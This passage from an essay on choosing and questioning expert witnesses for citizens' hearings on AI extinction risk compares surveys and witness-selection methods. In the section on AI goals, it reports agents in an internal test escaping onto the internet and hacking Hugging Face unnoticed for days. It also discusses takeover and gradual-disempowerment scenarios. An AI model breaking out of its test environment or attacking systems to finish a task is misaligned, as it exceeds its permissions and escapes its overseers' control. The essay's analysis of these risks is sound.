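| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities, within five years | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity within a five-year period, by 2100 | Median 2% |
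| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, rapid progress | The same | Median 10% |

A witness who quoted the 21.5% at a hearing on extinction would mislead the jurors. The survey behind that figure would count a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody as a catastrophe, while the Forecasting Research Institute's question requires more than 800 million deaths.

The institute's figures are more useful because they give a rough upper limit for extinction estimates. Human extinction would also kill more than a tenth of humanity, so unless people died out very slowly, the median estimate for extinction under the same conditions should be no higher than 2% or 10%. The gap between those two figures shows how much the estimated risk depends on the speed of AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, while in the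 slow one it is only a capable assistant.

Some researchers distrust such surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to answer the 2023 one because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concludes that the existential threat is not most researchers' main worry.

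The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which she sees every day. Jurors should probably hear both results. If they hear only the 5%, they may think researchers are preoccupied with extinction, and if they hear only the answers to the open question, they may think researchers have dismissed it.

Organisers with a few months to prepare should run a new survey of experts, using exactly the question they will put to the witnesses. They should ask about extinction separately from existential catastrophe, specify a date, and count the experts who decline to name a figure. They could then give the jurors the kind of statement of expert opinion that worked fairly well in the climate experiments.

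### The motion decides who is in the minority

If the organisers choose the motion "AI will probably cause human extinction", an expert who agrees must put the chance above 50%. At most about a third of researchers in the 2023 survey gave 50% or more, because a larger share would have pushed the mean above 16.2%. The real share was probably much smaller. A witness who supports this motion therefore holds a minority view among the researchers surveyed.

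Suppose the motion is instead that governments should help to slow AI down because of the danger. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. On this motion, the witness who is worried about AI may well speak for the majority.

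The evidence for a majority is weaker than it looks. Signatures on a statement don't show what researchers who didn't sign it think, and a researcher may want to slow AI down to protect jobs rather than to prevent extinction. Opinion also seemed more divided in an earlier survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), where four in ten researchers said that AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible and 29% wanted to push ahead.

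Still, the two motions divide experts differently. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 8% would probably oppose the first motion and might well support the second. Equal teams of witnesses would make the first motion look more popular among experts than it is, and might also overstate expert opposition to the second. An organiser can avoid much of this by asking the witnesses questions instead of having them debate a motion.

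### Pairs, random draws and lines of argument

The organisers still have to decide which experts to invite. Suppose that 100 experts have views on the subject, and that they fall into four groups (the numbers are invented):

- 40 think AI will remain far less capable than people for many decades.
- 30 think AI will soon be extremely capable but that people will keep control of it.
- 20 think people will gradually lose control to AI, but will survive.
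- 10 think AI will probably kill everyone.

If the organisers invite one expert who expects extinction and one who doesn't, a view held by 10% of experts gets half the speaking time. The expert who doesn't expect extinction will probably come from the first or second group, and the jurors may never hear about the third.

The organisers could instead draw six experts by lot. This is fair on average, but the jurors attend only one hearing, and a single draw can misrepresent expert opinion. There is a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that none of the six expects extinction, and a 35% chance that exactly one does. In the remaining 11% of draws, two or more expect it, so a view held by a tenth of experts gets at least a third of the time.

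Adding witnesses would raise the chance of including at least one who expects extinction, but only slowly. The organisers would have to draw 22 witnesses for that chance to reach 90%. The South Australian jury on nuclear power heard 23, but most juries don't have time for that many.

A third method is to invite one expert for each line of argument.

| | One pair | Six drawn by lot | One per line of argument |
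|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for the 10% who expect extinction | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Chance that nobody speaks for them | 0% | 53% | 0% |
| Lines of argument heard, out of four | 2 | 3 on average | 4 |

If the organisers pick six witnesses at random, jurors have only a 24% chance of hearing all four lines. Inviting one expert per line guarantees that they hear all four, but gives the smallest group as much time as the largest. The organisers would therefore have to tell jurors how many experts hold each view, and repeat the number when they introduce each witness. The false-balance experiments suggest this would correct most, but not all, of the false impression that the views are equally common among experts.

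Choosing by line of argument also gives power to whoever draws up the list. A campaigner could ask for three seats by describing one view in three ways. The organisers could limit this by treating two views as separate only if their holders would answer at least one of the hearing's main questions differently. They could then draw a name by lot within each group, so that nobody could accuse them of picking a weak speaker for the side they dislike. The draw would include only experts willing to come, and the Scottish organisers had to approach 25 people to find seven.

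### Four witnesses and four questions

The forecasters and AI experts who argued for eight weeks in 2023 disagreed about when AI would become powerful, what goals it would have, how hard it is to kill everyone and how society would respond. A joint session can use these four questions as its agenda. The witnesses would first write a joint statement, as experts do in English courts. The chair would then put each question to all of them in turn.

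The chair should ask for more than a probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a star on one of the six sides, rules it out on two, and leaves three unknown, which Lohn writes as [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Someone asked for a single probability might say one in three, because a third of the visible sides have a star, and listeners wouldn't learn that half the die was hidden.

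Two witnesses could both put the chance of catastrophe at 25%. The first might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], claiming to know the situation well and to find the evidence three to one against. The second might mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], because he has almost no evidence and the little he has is also three to one against. Lohn recommends asking how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and then how strong it is that the event won't.

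These questions would also help with a witness who refuses to give a probability. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. A critic like her could decline to name a figure and still say what evidence exists. But an expert who had to guess one number may now have to guess three. The jurors will also eventually have to judge whether the risk is big enough to act on.

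The answers below come from published statements by people who mostly never debated each other, so the answers show what a chair would need to follow up.

### How capable will AI become, and when?

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists dates that well-known experts have given for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected it in 2026 or 2027, and Geoffrey Hinton between 2028 and 2030. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said 2030 to 2035, and Yann LeCun 2040 to 2050 or later.

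Hinton and LeCun contradict each other here only if they mean the same thing by AGI. A chair could check this by naming a task, such as running a company for a year without human help, and asking both when they expect AI to be able to do it. These forecasts are from 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so the witnesses should give new ones.

Much depends on whether AI can take over AI research. If it can, each generation of systems could help build the next one faster. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers about this in August and September 2025. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, they note that many leading researchers expect such a loop to make AI more transformative than any earlier technology. *Pacing the Frontier*, a signed statement, says that the leading companies think they could be close to automating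 AI research.

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September started a public argument about extinction, told the New York council that AI now writes most of the code at the AI companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. A sceptic could accept this and reply that writing code is only part of research. The chair should then ask both witnesses which parts people still have to do, and when they expect AI to take over each one. Their answers would give jurors more detail than a single date from each witness.

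Other experts focus on how quickly AI will be adopted. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology, whose effects will spread over decades because organisations take time to change how they work. They could be right about most businesses even if Hinton is right about what AI can do in a laboratory. To draw out a direct disagreement, the chair would have to ask whether AI could become dangerous before most organisations have adopted it.

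### Would it pursue goals against ours?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, told the council that the companies are bad at noticing when an AI system has the wrong goals, and are getting worse at it. He thought their safety fixes might prove to be "duct tape that will fall off later". In his main example, agents in an internal OpenAI test got onto the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI took days to find out.

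Jurors can check when OpenAI found out, but the incident doesn't show what goals the agents had. An agent may break into a computer because that is the quickest way to finish its task. That would still be dangerous, but it is a different problem from a system whose goal is to gain power for itself. The chair should ask Kokotajlo which problem he thinks the incident showed, and ask a sceptic what an agent would have to do to change the sceptic's mind.

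Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, holds a view that doesn't fit either side. At a discussion in Washington in spring 2026, transcribed in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he said that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe enough. He thinks present systems only process information and don't really understand people. He also thinks they learn bad behaviour from human data, and his institute found a human counterpart for each of 94 classes of AI threat. He disagreed with David Krueger, another speaker, about how a superintelligence would treat people, arguing that if humans become kinder to other species, they might teach it to be "super altruistic".

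Like the worried side, Zeng wants to stop superintelligence for now, but he explains the danger differently and is more hopeful about the long run. In a two-team debate, he would be on Krueger's side, and the audience might never learn how they differ. His hope also raises the question of why a system that doesn't understand what people mean by love would learn kindness from them.

Yoshua Bengio and LeCun are closer on this question than their places in the Toronto debate suggest. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) describes a recent open letter by Bengio, co-president of LawZero, asking workers at leading AI companies to consider leaving, partly to allow more time to develop AI that is safe by design. LeCun also put his hopes in a new design. They seem to disagree about how dangerous the present designs will become before anyone builds a safer one, and a chair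 could ask them about this.

### Could it kill everyone?

This is where witnesses most often appear to answer the same question when they are answering different ones. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites estimates by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports the figure given by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified in New York with Coxon. Amodei's estimate is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

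| Expert | Estimate | Of what | By when, or on what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | No date given |
| Williams | 70%, reportedly | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Turner | About one in three | AI takeover | No date given |
| Coxon | Over 50% | Humanity loses control | "On the current path" |
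| Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | No date given |

All six would probably be on the same side of a debate, but no two estimated the same thing. Coxon thinks humanity will more likely than not lose control, and that this *could* end in extinction. If he put the chance of losing control at 60%, and the chance that such a loss would kill everyone at 25%, his figure for extinction would be 15%. He might then be less pessimistic about extinction than Irving, although his testimony sounds similar.

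Jurors also need to hear how people would die. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an early essay by Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, who thought an AI would probably not care much about people either way but might wipe them out while using their resources for something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument, based on the many local resources that people need to survive. These arguments explain why an AI system might cause extinction without hating anyone, but not how it would get the power to do so, or why nobody would survive in a remote place, which was the sceptics' objection in 2023.

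A third position is that people could lose control without anybody attacking them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others call this gradual disempowerment. In their account, the risk comes from several parts of society each moving a little further from human influence. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, has a related worry about AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and form "autonomous digital corporations, or even societies" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

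A witness with this view might put extinction at 2% and a permanent loss of control at 40%. She would look like a sceptic if the chair asked only about extinction, but jurors might group her with the people who expect everyone to die if the chair asked about any existential catastrophe. The chair should ask each witness for both figures, and whether a world in which people live comfortably but no longer decide anything would count as an existential catastrophe.

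### Would society stop it?

LeCun said before the Toronto debate that people wouldn't build advanced AI if they found they couldn't make it safe. *Pacing the Frontier* comes close to directly contradicting him, saying that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Both witnesses can use the Hugging Face incident to support their case. OpenAI paused some development of advanced models afterwards, according to Axios, so a sceptic can say that a company noticed a danger and reacted. Kokotajlo can reply that the company needed days to notice, and that a more capable system might leave it no time. The two witnesses could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether a later warning would come early enough. The chair should ask each of them which company responses to the next incident would make them more worried, and which would make them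 less worried.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But such a restriction can delay one product without slowing the development of the next. The forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before AI killed a tenth of humanity.

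The US government has so far rejected a slowdown. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). In the five polls Hendrix collected, between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A witness who expects society to stop a dangerous AI could cite these polls, and the opposing witness could respond with Trump's statement.

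Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University who spoke on the same panel as Zeng, would challenge both of them. He denied that the US and China are in a race. If he is right, one of the main arguments against slowing down is much weaker. An American official might reply that Xue has his own country's interests in mind, and Xue could say the same of the official. Xue also thought that American and Chinese scientists could work together on safety standards, but he found existing international efforts fragmented and not very effective, because the risks are uncertain, AI changes faster than governments do, and the big powers distrust each other.

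Several of the estimates depend on this fourth question. Williams's 70% assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and Coxon's applies to the current path. The fire chief and the outside observer in Byrnes's comparison, described earlier, disagreed for the same reason. A chair can ask each witness for one estimate if governments do nothing new and another if they agree to slow down. A witness who answers 40% and 5% thinks a slowdown would remove most of the risk. If she answers 40% and 35%, the jurors should ask why she wants a slowdown.

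### Who pays the witnesses

Nearly everyone who knows enough to testify has something to gain or lose. A company employee may own shares or fear for his job, and so may play down the danger. But critics also accuse the industry of exaggerating it. Shendruk calls the probability of doom the industry's favourite "statistic" and thinks it distracts from what is really going on. So a juror can find a reason to dismiss a company witness whether he says the risk is low or high.

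The same applies to witnesses from outside the companies. Soares has a book to sell and runs an organisation that exists because of the risk, and Kokotajlo and Bengio also lead organisations concerned with it. Professors who think the danger is small may have built their reputations on that view or have research grants from technology companies. LeCun worked for Meta when he debated in Toronto. These interests don't show that any of them is wrong. Similarly, Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic over his view, which is some evidence that he is sincere but doesn't show that he is right.

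The organisers should send every witness the same short form before the hearing and give jurors the answers. Witnesses would state who pays them, whether they own shares or options in an AI company, whether they have a book or organisation that depends on their position, and what they have publicly predicted. Their predictions matter because a witness may find it hard to abandon a famous forecast, even with no money at stake.

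Disclosing witnesses' employers could still bias the hearing if jurors trust some employers much more than others. In the Swiss survey, 57% trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, and only 10% trusted technology companies. If all the sceptics came from companies and all the worried witnesses from universities, jurors might decide largely by employer, as some may have done in the Scottish wind-farm juries. There are enough worried company employees and sceptical professors for both sides to include witnesses from companies and universities.

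The chair and the organisers should fill in the form too. Someone who has worked on AI safety for ten years may be the best prepared to chair a joint session, but jurors should know about that work before she decides which answers to follow up.
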